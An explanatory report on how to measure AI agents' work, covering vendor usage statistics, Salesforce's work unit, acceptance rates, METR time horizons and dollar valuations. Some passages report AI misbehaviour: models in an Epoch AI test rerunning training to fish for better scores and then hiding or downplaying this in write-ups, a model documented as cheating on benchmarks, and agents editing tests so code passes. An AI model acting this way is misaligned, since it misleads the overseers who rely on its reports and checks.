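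Adding up the hours that sessions stay open would create the opposite error and overstate the agents' work. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) describes a study that Anthropic published in October about its own workforce. In interactive sessions, the agent spent 80 percent of the time waiting for a person to answer. By August, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. That ratio would fall if Anthropic gave its staff a faster model, even if the agents did the same jobs.

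Claude Code also logs approvals and interruptions, which are closer to what overseers want to know. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Whether supervision appears to weaken or strengthen with experience therefore depends on which measure is used. Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. This fits both trends, but a session without interruptions produces the same log whether or not the user was watching closely.

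### What counts as success in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's June 2026 study used Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A model assigned each session to one of nine kinds of work. Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent of sessions, while writing documents and analysing data together rose from about 10 to 20 percent. The study checked the model's labels against telemetry, which recorded code changes in more than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code.

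Success is harder to check. One classifier, a model instructed to sort transcripts into categories, labeled each session by whether the person succeeded, partly succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. Another rated the evidence of success, such as commits that matched the task, passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. Anthropic counts a session as a "verified success" if the first classifier labeled it successful and the second found at least one piece of hard evidence. A verified success therefore has supporting evidence in the transcript, but the customer may still reject the work later.

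Success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. Sessions by users whom the model rated as novices reached verified success 15 percent of the time and at least partial success 77 percent of the time. For users rated intermediate or higher, verified success ranged from 28 to 33 percent and at least partial success from 91 to 92 percent. These rates exclude the roughly 8 percent of sessions that had no clear goal.

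The model also rated users' expertise from the transcript, based on how precisely they framed their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. These signals overlap with the evidence for success. For example, a user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as hard evidence of success. Part of the gap in success between novices and everyone else may therefore come from the rating method.

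Anthropic compared only sessions from similar occupations that had the same kind of work, estimated task value, month and subject, but these controls don't remove the overlap. It saw a similar problem when it compared occupations. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, slightly above software engineers. They may direct agents well, or they may be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

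Anthropic can't easily verify its classifiers' labels by having people check them, because many sessions are too long and complex for people to judge reliably. The classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but two models trained in similar ways can make the same mistakes. Changing the classifier could also raise or lower the measured success rate from one report to the next, unless Anthropic also ran the new classifier on the old transcripts.

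The study leaves out runs in which no person takes part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. If the billing company moved its invoice checks from an engineer's session to a nightly schedule, the checks would no longer appear in the data, even though the agent would be doing the same work. This omission matters most to overseers, because these runs are probably the least supervised.

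If users automate their most routine jobs first, the remaining interactive sessions will look more demanding on average, even if nobody's work has changed. This may explain part of the roughly 25 percent rise Anthropic reports in the value of a typical task, as estimated from freelance prices.

### Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit

Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customer service, and its Agentforce platform lets customers add agents. In February 2026 the company began publishing its own measure of agent activity. Salesforce's *The Agentic Work Unit* defines the unit as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent", meaning a prompt processed, a reasoning chain completed or a tool invoked.

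The explanation is much looser than the definition. Most people would call the billing repair one task, but under the explanation it could count as 1 unit for the engineer's prompt, 60 for the tool calls, or more if each completed chain of reasoning also counts. The discarded run made 135 tool calls, so it could count as more than twice as many units as the successful one.

Salesforce justifies the unit by arguing that tokens measure how much an AI talks, not how much work it completes. The unit avoids one serious fault of token counts, which rise when an agent re-reads its history even though it makes no extra tool calls.

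According to Constellation Research's *Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit* (2026), Patrick Stokes, a Salesforce president, said the company could compare customers' tokens with their units to find customers that use many tokens but get little done. By the time it reported its results for the year to January 2026, Salesforce (2026) had counted 2.4 billion units and 19 trillion tokens, or about 7,900 tokens per unit. The billing repair used about as many tokens as 500 average units, so the average unit must be a very small piece of work.

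That ratio can't distinguish useful work from waste. Both billing runs used about 67,000 tokens per tool call, so they would look equally efficient even though the engineer threw one away. A customer could also improve its ratio by splitting up the work. An agent that updates ten customer records with one tool call gets credit for one unit. If it makes ten calls in a single response, it gets credit for ten units while using only slightly more tokens.

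Constellation Research welcomed the unit as a starting point for discussion but wanted measures of real outcomes as soon as possible. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told investors at the launch that the company was "still trying to figure out exactly what these numbers mean".

The count has grown very quickly. The table combines figures from the launch, Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?*, the results Salesforce (2026) published in August, and EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026).

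| Quarter ending | Units | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 771 million | 57 percent |
| April 2026 | 1.6 billion | 111 percent |
| July 2026 | 3.2 billion | 97 percent |
| October 2026 | 7.2 billion | 80 percent, on a restated base |

Salesforce's quarterly figures don't form a consistent series. The company reported a total of 2.4 billion units up to January and another 1.6 billion in the next quarter, which add up to 4.0 billion, but it gave the new total as 3.8 billion. Rounding can't explain a gap that large. Units from service agents, which handle customers' cases, rose from 129 million to 232 million in the same quarter. That is an increase of 80 percent, but Salesforce reported 66 percent, which implies that it had raised the earlier figure to about 140 million.

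In December it restated the July quarter as 4 billion units instead of 3.2 billion. Comparing October with the restated figure is correct, because the original figure would have inflated growth to 125 percent. But the earlier growth rates still use the old basis.

The unit also includes activity that most people wouldn't call agent work, such as AI search and file summaries in Slack, Salesforce's messaging service. Activity from Slack's AI grew by 347 percent in the April quarter, mainly because of an assistant called Slackbot. Service agents' share of all units fell from about 17 percent in the January quarter to under 15 percent in the April quarter. A company can raise its total sharply by adding an assistant to a popular messaging service, even if its customers don't give agents any more jobs.

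Revenue grew much more slowly than units, which nearly doubled. Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, rose about 25%, from about 1.2 billion dollars in the April quarter to just over 1.5 billion in the July quarter. Part of that rise occurred because Salesforce had begun to include Slackbot and other AI products in the revenue figure.

Faisal's *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (2026) reports that the December results gave no separate Agentforce revenue and directed investors to the units instead. This may be because Salesforce increasingly includes agents in the licences that customers already buy. In May, it had regrouped its revenue because Agentforce was now part of every application (Salesforce, 2026). But Faisal also cites the news site Semafor's point that companies usually stop publishing a figure when it no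 longer helps their story, though this doesn't prove that the revenue fell. Customers' accounts were less positive than the unit count. In late August, TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* reported that customers were still working out how to benefit from agents.

### Usage reports from OpenAI and Perplexity

Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not software developers. They also found that users' requests had become more complex, citing a nearly tenfold rise since the start of the year in the share of individual users who requested at least one task that the researchers estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

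The share of users who submit at least one long request can rise because people use the product more, even if the mix of requests stays the same. If one request in 1,000 is long, about 1 percent of users who make 10 requests each will submit at least one long request, compared with about 9.5 percent of users who make 100 each. Agents do receive more long requests when use increases, but the typical request is no more complex. The share of all requests that are long would distinguish heavier use from a shift toward more complex requests.

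The most dramatic increases are among OpenAI's own staff. In June 2026 the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens a month as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. Output tokens exclude the repeated reading that dominates most token totals, but the increase still reflects a change of product as well as more work. Over this period Codex largely replaced ChatGPT for work within the company, and an agent writes text at every step of a job that a chatbot might answer once.

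*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) compares two products from the search company Perplexity, its search product and Computer, an agent that plans and carries out whole tasks. The study uses 10,000 pairs of Perplexity sessions that began with nearly identical requests, one in each product. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds, a 48-fold difference. Because the requests match, harder tasks can't explain the gap. But the gap is in machine time, and Computer may have spent some of its 26 minutes on steps that added nothing to the result.

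The paper therefore also checks what users wrote next for signs of dissatisfaction, which appeared after 1.3 percent of requests to Computer and 2.9 percent of requests to Search. This is some evidence that the extra time improved the results, though the measure misses users who gave up without writing anything. The researchers used models for much of their classification, so Perplexity's figures have the same weaknesses as Anthropic's.

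The paper's adoption figure depends heavily on its starting point. Over three months, the cumulative number of requests to Computer reached 84 times its first-week total. Thirteen weeks of constant use would have produced a total 13 times the first week's, so the average week was about six and a half times as busy as the first. That is still rapid growth from a product's launch.

Figures from different vendors are hard to combine, even when they seem to describe the same thing. Perplexity's 26 minutes per session is about 35 times Anthropic's median turn of 45 seconds, but a session can contain several turns, and the two products do different work. In Microsoft's Copilot records, an average turn contained 6.6 calls to the model, while each Claude Code prompt led to about 10 actions. These may describe nearly the same behaviour, because a model can request several tool calls in one response.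 *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the outside firm Jellyfish Research, counts consecutive command-line interactions as a turn and studies the longest 1% of turns, while Anthropic's 99.9th percentile marks the longest 0.1%.

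## Counting completed tasks and checking that the work was accepted

A vendor's logs can show that an agent worked for 25 minutes and made 60 tool calls, but not whether anyone kept the result. A count of accepted completions includes only finished tasks that passed an outside check. Anthropic's "verified success" is a rough version of this measure, but it relies on evidence from within the session.

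### How to build the count

Counting completed tasks first requires choosing a unit. In software, this is usually the pull request, a set of changes that a developer submits for others to review and merge into the product. Pull requests are easy to count because GitHub, where many developers store and share their code, records the author, date and outcome of each one.

Whoever counts the tasks then has to decide who judges the work and how long to wait before treating the judgement as final. A software maintainer may merge a change on Monday and undo it on Thursday because it broke something else, but a count published on Tuesday would include it. One remedy is to set a reversal window, such as 30 days, and count only the changes that are not undone within it. Every month needs the same window. Otherwise, the latest months look best only because people have had less time to find faults in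 the work.

Finally, the counter divides by all attempts, including the abandoned ones:

acceptance rate = (accepted − reversed) / attempts

Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 repairs in a month. The agents report 90 as finished, and 75 pass the automatic tests. Maintainers merge 60, and 6 of those fail within 30 days. The company has 54 accepted completions, an acceptance rate of 54 percent.

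The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If an agent has a 40 percent chance of fixing a bug on each run, and engineers run it up to five times per bug, they will fix 92 percent of the bugs. A forecaster who wants to know how many bugs agents will fix needs the 92 percent figure, while an overseer needs both figures because they also have to follow the failed runs.

### The agent's own report

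An agent's own judgment is the least reliable check on its work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on a graphics processor to invent a new training method for language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

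The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that they did little or closely followed earlier work. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

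These two projects show why a count of completed tasks can't rely on agents' own reports, especially in research, where checking a result may take nearly as much skill as producing it. Two projects are too few to show how often agents exaggerate.

### Automatic tests

Tests are independent of the agent and cost almost nothing to run, but they check only what their writers thought of, and they can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, was for a long time the standard measure of coding agents. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. As a result, nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low.

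An agent may also pass a test without doing the work. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while OpenAI's documentation for the model says that it sometimes cheats. When METR (2026) measured the same model on its suite of software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR chose to detect and treat cheating. Counting completed tasks with tests requires similar choices, and people who choose differently will get different totals from the same runs.

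### Reviewers and employers

A reviewer can notice that a change is badly written or in the wrong place even though it passes every test. The coding company Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark around this judgement, to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent gets a copy of a real open-source project and one hard issue to fix without help. Hidden tests check the change, and graders apply criteria that maintainers wrote. These cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's conventions.

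Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1 percent, in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). This score doesn't predict how many of an agent's changes a company would merge, because FrontierCode deliberately uses difficult issues and most everyday changes are easier. Written criteria also can't capture everything a maintainer might object to.

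Employers can judge agents' work by their own standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including two that lead Epoch AI's capability index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. For open-ended work, an expert may be the only possible judge. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents' recent progress on research benchmarks has come on tasks where success is easy to verify.

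Outside benchmarks, many changes get no human reviewer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public AI projects of 224 organisations on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without signs of AI use. For pull requests with such signs, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the study weighted its figures by contributor, so a few very active contributors probably caused it. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the review rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, and later fell below 30 percent.

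Paying customers have more reason than a colleague to check the work closely, because a bad result costs them money. Continued use is even stronger evidence that the work was good. If the company's bills are right three months after the repair, the repair worked, regardless of what the maintainer thought of it. But this evidence takes time to collect, and use also depends on things other than quality, such as advertising.

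### 802 developers and a target of twice the output

The best test of merged pull requests as a measure of work comes from a mid-sized software company that made them a target. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the results are closer to a best case than to an average.

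Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who submitted nothing, rose by a factor of 2.31.

To find out how much of the doubling came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began to use it, then subtracted the change over the same period among colleagues whose AI use stayed constant. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling happened for all developers at once in early 2026. Better models or something unrelated to AI may have caused it, so AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times its earlier level.

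Even the lower figure is uncertain. The simplest comparison gives an average gain of 42 percent after adoption. Two stricter methods give 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The estimated gain in output was 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones.

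The researchers found little sign that the engineers gamed the target. Output barely moved when the company announced the goal, and it rose only as each developer started using AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting work into more pull requests would have made it smaller. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

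The evidence on size is weaker than it looks because coding agents tend to write longer code than people do. An engineer using an agent could split one job into two changes, each longer than a single change written by hand would have been. He et al. note that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes.

The larger problem was that the meaning of "merged" changed. The company received 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

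| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| An automated AI review | 19 percent | 84 percent |

If these shares apply to the same months as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. A chart of merged changes would show only that the company's output had doubled, but an overseer would care more about the rise in unreviewed pull requests.

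The quality of the work didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that the company later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix within two weeks of an AI-written change than to submit a new feature. But when fewer people read the code, they may also notice fewer faults. These indicators also miss faults that surface months later and code that has become harder to maintain.

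### From written code to used software

Merged changes are still an intermediate product, because customers use the released software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through the later stages of development. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the week of adoption might have been using it privately. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that finish a task alone.

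| Stage | Output after adopting all the tools, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Depending on the measure, a statistician could correctly report that AI multiplied developers' output by 17 or raised it by 30 percent. The 30 percent figure counts releases, which leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases themselves. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 145 percent instead of 180, still far more than releases.

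Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines what the previous stage delivers with people's effort. If the previous stage delivers *A* times as much and people's effort stays the same, the output of this stage grows by a factor of

*G* = [*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is how strongly output responds to a small increase from the previous stage, and *σ* is how easily that increase can replace human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete data is *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so *ρ* is −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.3. For that increase, the formula predicts 1.55 times as many changed files, and the measured figure was 1.51. Repeating the calculation stage by stage gives 9 percent more releases, close to the measured 10 percent.

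In this model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10 percent, because people still have to review, combine and publish it. The paper presents the model as a simplification, and agents do better than it predicts because they also take over some of the later stages. If they keep doing so, the gap between commits and releases should narrow, and forecasts that assume a constant ratio will be wrong.

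App store data show whether people used the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 to 13,000 a month. But total use of each month's new apps in the three months after release did not increase. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent.

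Some of the additional apps may still have been useful. If the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Apps also compete for limited attention, so a good one may go unnoticed. And agents may do much of their work on software that companies build for themselves, such as the billing repair, which doesn't appear in the stores.

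Other public counts have the same limits. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found about 1.1 million public GitHub files named AGENTS.md, which hold instructions for coding agents. It cautions that the rise in public activity doesn't show how much additional usable software people produced.

In music, the gap between how much is produced and how much is wanted is even wider. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of their streams were fraudulent, usually because someone was using software to collect royalties. If 85 percent were still fraudulent, real people listening to AI tracks would account for less than half a percent of Deezer's streams.

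The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because new uploads compete with decades of older music and Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. Even so, if we counted finished tracks, AI would make up about half of all new music on peak days, while its share of listening would be close to zero.

### The cost of a merged change

Companies that sell analytics software often divide a customer's AI spending by its number of merged pull requests. The spending has to include failed runs. The billing company's merged repair cost $19.50 in computing with the failed run included, and $6 without it.

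*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* summarises several vendors' figures. In one data set, the heaviest tenth of AI users merged nearly three times as many pull requests a week as the lightest tenth, but each one cost about 300 times as much. Another vendor found that merged output per dollar fell by about 70 percent during 2026. These vendors only partly disclose their methods, and they sell tools for managing the costs they report.

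The 300-fold figure is also easy to misread. A developer who hardly uses AI writes most changes by hand, so dividing a tiny AI bill by all the changes gives a cost per change close to zero. That leaves out the developer's wages, which are most of the cost, whereas a heavy user's ratio includes the cost of the work that agents did. The ratio would be fairer if it covered only changes that agents wrote and included the wages of the people who directed the agents and reviewed their work.

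At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. In April 2026, this came to about $19 per pull request. A half-hour review like the one for the billing repair costs $40, about twice that amount. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, but part of this increase may reflect a change of tools, because many developers still used the coding tool Cursor in July 2025 and the figures omit its costs.

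### Paying for a resolved conversation

Some customer-service vendors charge per completed task. In 2023, Intercom introduced a price of 99 cents per resolution for its agent, Fin. The company counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer was satisfactory or left after the agent's last answer without asking for more help.

Under this rule, a customer who leaves without replying counts as a success. Many leave because they have their answer, but others give up, telephone instead or take their business elsewhere. If, in 1,000 conversations, 200 customers confirm the answer, 500 leave without replying and 300 ask for a person, the vendor bills for 700 resolutions, or $693. If a fifth of the customers who left without replying still have their problem, the agent resolved only 600 conversations, and each actual resolution cost about $1.16.

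Charging per resolution still gives the vendor a better incentive than charging per token, since the vendor earns nothing when the customer asks for a person. But it also gives the vendor a reason to make it hard to ask for a person. The company that buys the service can check for this by counting how many "resolved" customers contact it again within a week by any route. The vendor usually can't, because it doesn't see customers' phone calls to the company.

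### How people inflate the count, and how to stop them

Grading jobs by size limits how much anyone can inflate the task count by splitting one job into several pull requests. If someone other than the engineer grades each job as small, medium or large before work begins, a medium job split into five pull requests still counts as one medium job. The grades are usually based on an estimate of how long a person would need, so errors in that estimate also affect the grades.

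Choosing easy tasks to raise the success rate is harder to detect, because every completion is real. Suppose agents attempt 50 easy jobs and 50 hard ones, and succeed on 90 percent of the easy jobs and 30 percent of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 60 percent. The next year the company gives them 90 easy jobs and 10 hard ones, and they succeed on 85 percent of the easy jobs and 20 percent of the hard ones. The overall rate rises to 78.5 percent, although the agents did worse on both kinds of job. Publishing separate rates for easy and hard jobs would reveal the decline, as would calculating the overall rate with a fixed mix of jobs. With the first year's mix, the second year's rate is 52.5 percent.

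Agents and engineers can also weaken the check. An agent that can't make the program pass a test may change the test, and an engineer in a hurry may accept the change. Companies can keep some tests where the agent can't see or edit them, as FrontierCode does, and require a person to approve any change to the others.

Some defects pass every check, and other people have to deal with them later. If a merged repair miscalculates the tax, the accountants may not find the error until the end of the year, long after a 30-day window has closed. Tracking every job for a year would delay the figures too long for most purposes, but the company could track a small sample for a year and use the results to correct the monthly total.

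A company can estimate how much of the accepted work was sound by having independent reviewers re-check a random sample. If it accepts 10,000 completions and the reviewers find faults in 32 of 400, or 8 percent, the true fault rate is probably between 5 and 11 percent, so roughly 8,900 to 9,500 of the completions were sound. At half an hour each, the re-checks take 200 hours. They would take no longer if the company had accepted a million completions, because a sample of 400 would estimate the fault rate about as precisely.

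*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* proposes adding a fine for employees who approve defective work. In its model, the fine multiplied by the chance of an audit should equal the damage a defect causes, so that employees check as carefully as the company wants. The paper tested its ideas on simulated employees, and its argument assumes that the company can collect the fine. If a faulty repair costs $2,000 and auditors examine one job in 25, the fine would have to be $50,000, which no engineer could reasonably be asked to pay. An agent vendor could pay it, so such a fine fits a contract between companies better than a rule for staff.

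## Converting agent work into human hours and money

A count of accepted completions doesn't reflect how big each job was. Weighting each job by the time a person would have needed gives a total in hours, and multiplying that total by an hourly wage gives a value in money. Both units are easy to understand, but both depend on an estimate of the hours.

### From accepted jobs to hours

The human-time equivalent of a period's agent work is

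*E* = Σₖ (*n*ₖ × *a*ₖ × *h*ₖ) − *d*

Here *n*ₖ is the number of jobs of type *k* that agents attempted, *a*ₖ is the share that passed an outside check, *h*ₖ is the hours a qualified person would have needed for one such job, and *d* is the time people spent directing the agents and checking their work. The formula gives the human time that the agents freed, or the size of the work delivered if *d* is left out.

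In the billing example, the company accepted one of two attempts. If both bugs were three-hour jobs, the agents delivered 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 hours of work, or 2.5 hours after subtracting the maintainer's half-hour review. Suppose the engineer also spent 10 minutes writing each set of instructions and 20 minutes finding out that the second run had failed. Together with the review, this makes *d* 70 minutes and *E* 1 hour and 50 minutes. At $80 an hour, *E* is worth $147, or $127 after subtracting the cost of both runs.

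The time an agent saves can be negative. If a person could correct a spelling mistake in 5 minutes, but instructing the agent and checking its work takes 10, the company loses 5 minutes by using the agent.

The hours of accepted work have to be calculated separately for each type of job and then added, because agents succeed more often on small jobs. Suppose agents attempt 90 jobs of 20 minutes each, and people accept 90 percent of them. The agents also attempt 10 jobs of 10 hours each, and people accept one. The accepted work comes to 37 hours. Multiplying all 100 attempts by the overall acceptance rate of 82 percent and the average job length of 1.3 hours gives 107 hours, nearly three times too high.

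A company can take *n* and *a* from its own records and find *d* by asking staff to log their time. It has no record of *h*, so the published estimates matter most for this term.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long people take by paying them to do the work. It contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It then runs each AI agent six times on the same tasks and fits a curve:

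log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log *H* − log *t*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time people needed to do the task, and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is 50 percent, so *H* is the agent's 50 percent time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean two hours of running time. It also doesn't mean that an agent will succeed half the time on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

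A time horizon measures what an agent can do, not how much work it has done. METR regards a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so solving them all doesn't lengthen an agent's horizon, but they count as a thousand hours in the formula for *E*. An agent with a two-hour horizon could do a million hours of work in a year, while one with a hundred-hour horizon does none if nobody uses it.

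Time horizons are also less exact than the charts suggest, because the human times are uncertain. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest (METR 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and expected estimates for the newest models to be much noisier than in 2025 (Cotra 2026). In a separate note, METR (2026) calculated that allowing for noise in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, but it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

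METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 hours or 28. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and taking the failed ones into account raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

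Even a reliable trend in time horizons needs careful interpretation, because multiplying human time by the same factor doesn't always raise the difficulty for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

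In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. The models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

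Benchmark time horizons may not convert directly into hours of real work, much of which is open-ended. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from AI use inside their own companies. At 80 percent reliability, the METR-style figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from scores on a general capability index, which may account for part of the gap. Still, a gap this large means that multiplying a benchmark horizon by a number of agents does not give a reliable measure of work.

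### Claude's estimates of Claude's work

In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 real conversations and estimate how long each task would take a person with and without its help. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about an hour and a half without AI, and Claude reduced the time by about 80 percent.

These estimates cover tasks that people actually brought to the model, so they are closer than a time horizon to a measure of what AI has done. But the conversations don't include the time people spent checking and correcting the answers. If AI cuts a 90-minute task to 18 minutes, the saving is 80 percent, but another 20 minutes of checking reduces it to 58 percent.

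Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code estimated work in money instead of hours. A model estimated what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace, and Anthropic calibrated the estimates against a public set of real job postings. The average session's estimated value rose by 27 percent between October 2025 and April 2026, with rises of about 43 percent for building software, 34 percent for operating it and 32 percent for fixing it. Since all three rose by more than the average, other kinds of session must have risen less in value, or use must have shifted towards lower-value kinds.

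Anthropic calls the prices coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time, not as literal dollar amounts. The 27 percent rise is in the value of an average session, not in total value. If the number of sessions had tripled over the same months, total value would have risen 3.8-fold, but the study doesn't give the number of sessions on the product as a whole.

The figure covers the work people requested, whether or not they got it. If the billing engineer had run both repairs in Claude Code, the estimator could have priced both sessions similarly, even though the company used only one result. To estimate the work done, Anthropic would have to add up the prices of only the successful sessions.

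### Pricing whole assignments

Another approach is to test whether AI can match human work whose cost is known. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, does this with assignments from professional work, such as a music tour's profit-and-loss statement. Each assignment comes with an expert's finished version and the time it took. GDPval values the assignment by multiplying the expert's hours by the median hourly wage in the occupation.

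In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran AI models on the 220 public GDPval tasks, five for each of 44 occupations. An AI judge compared each model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The model was credited with the task's full dollar value if it won or tied, and with nothing if it lost. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced $74.19 of output and saved 1.64 hours of expert time per task, at a running cost of about $2.

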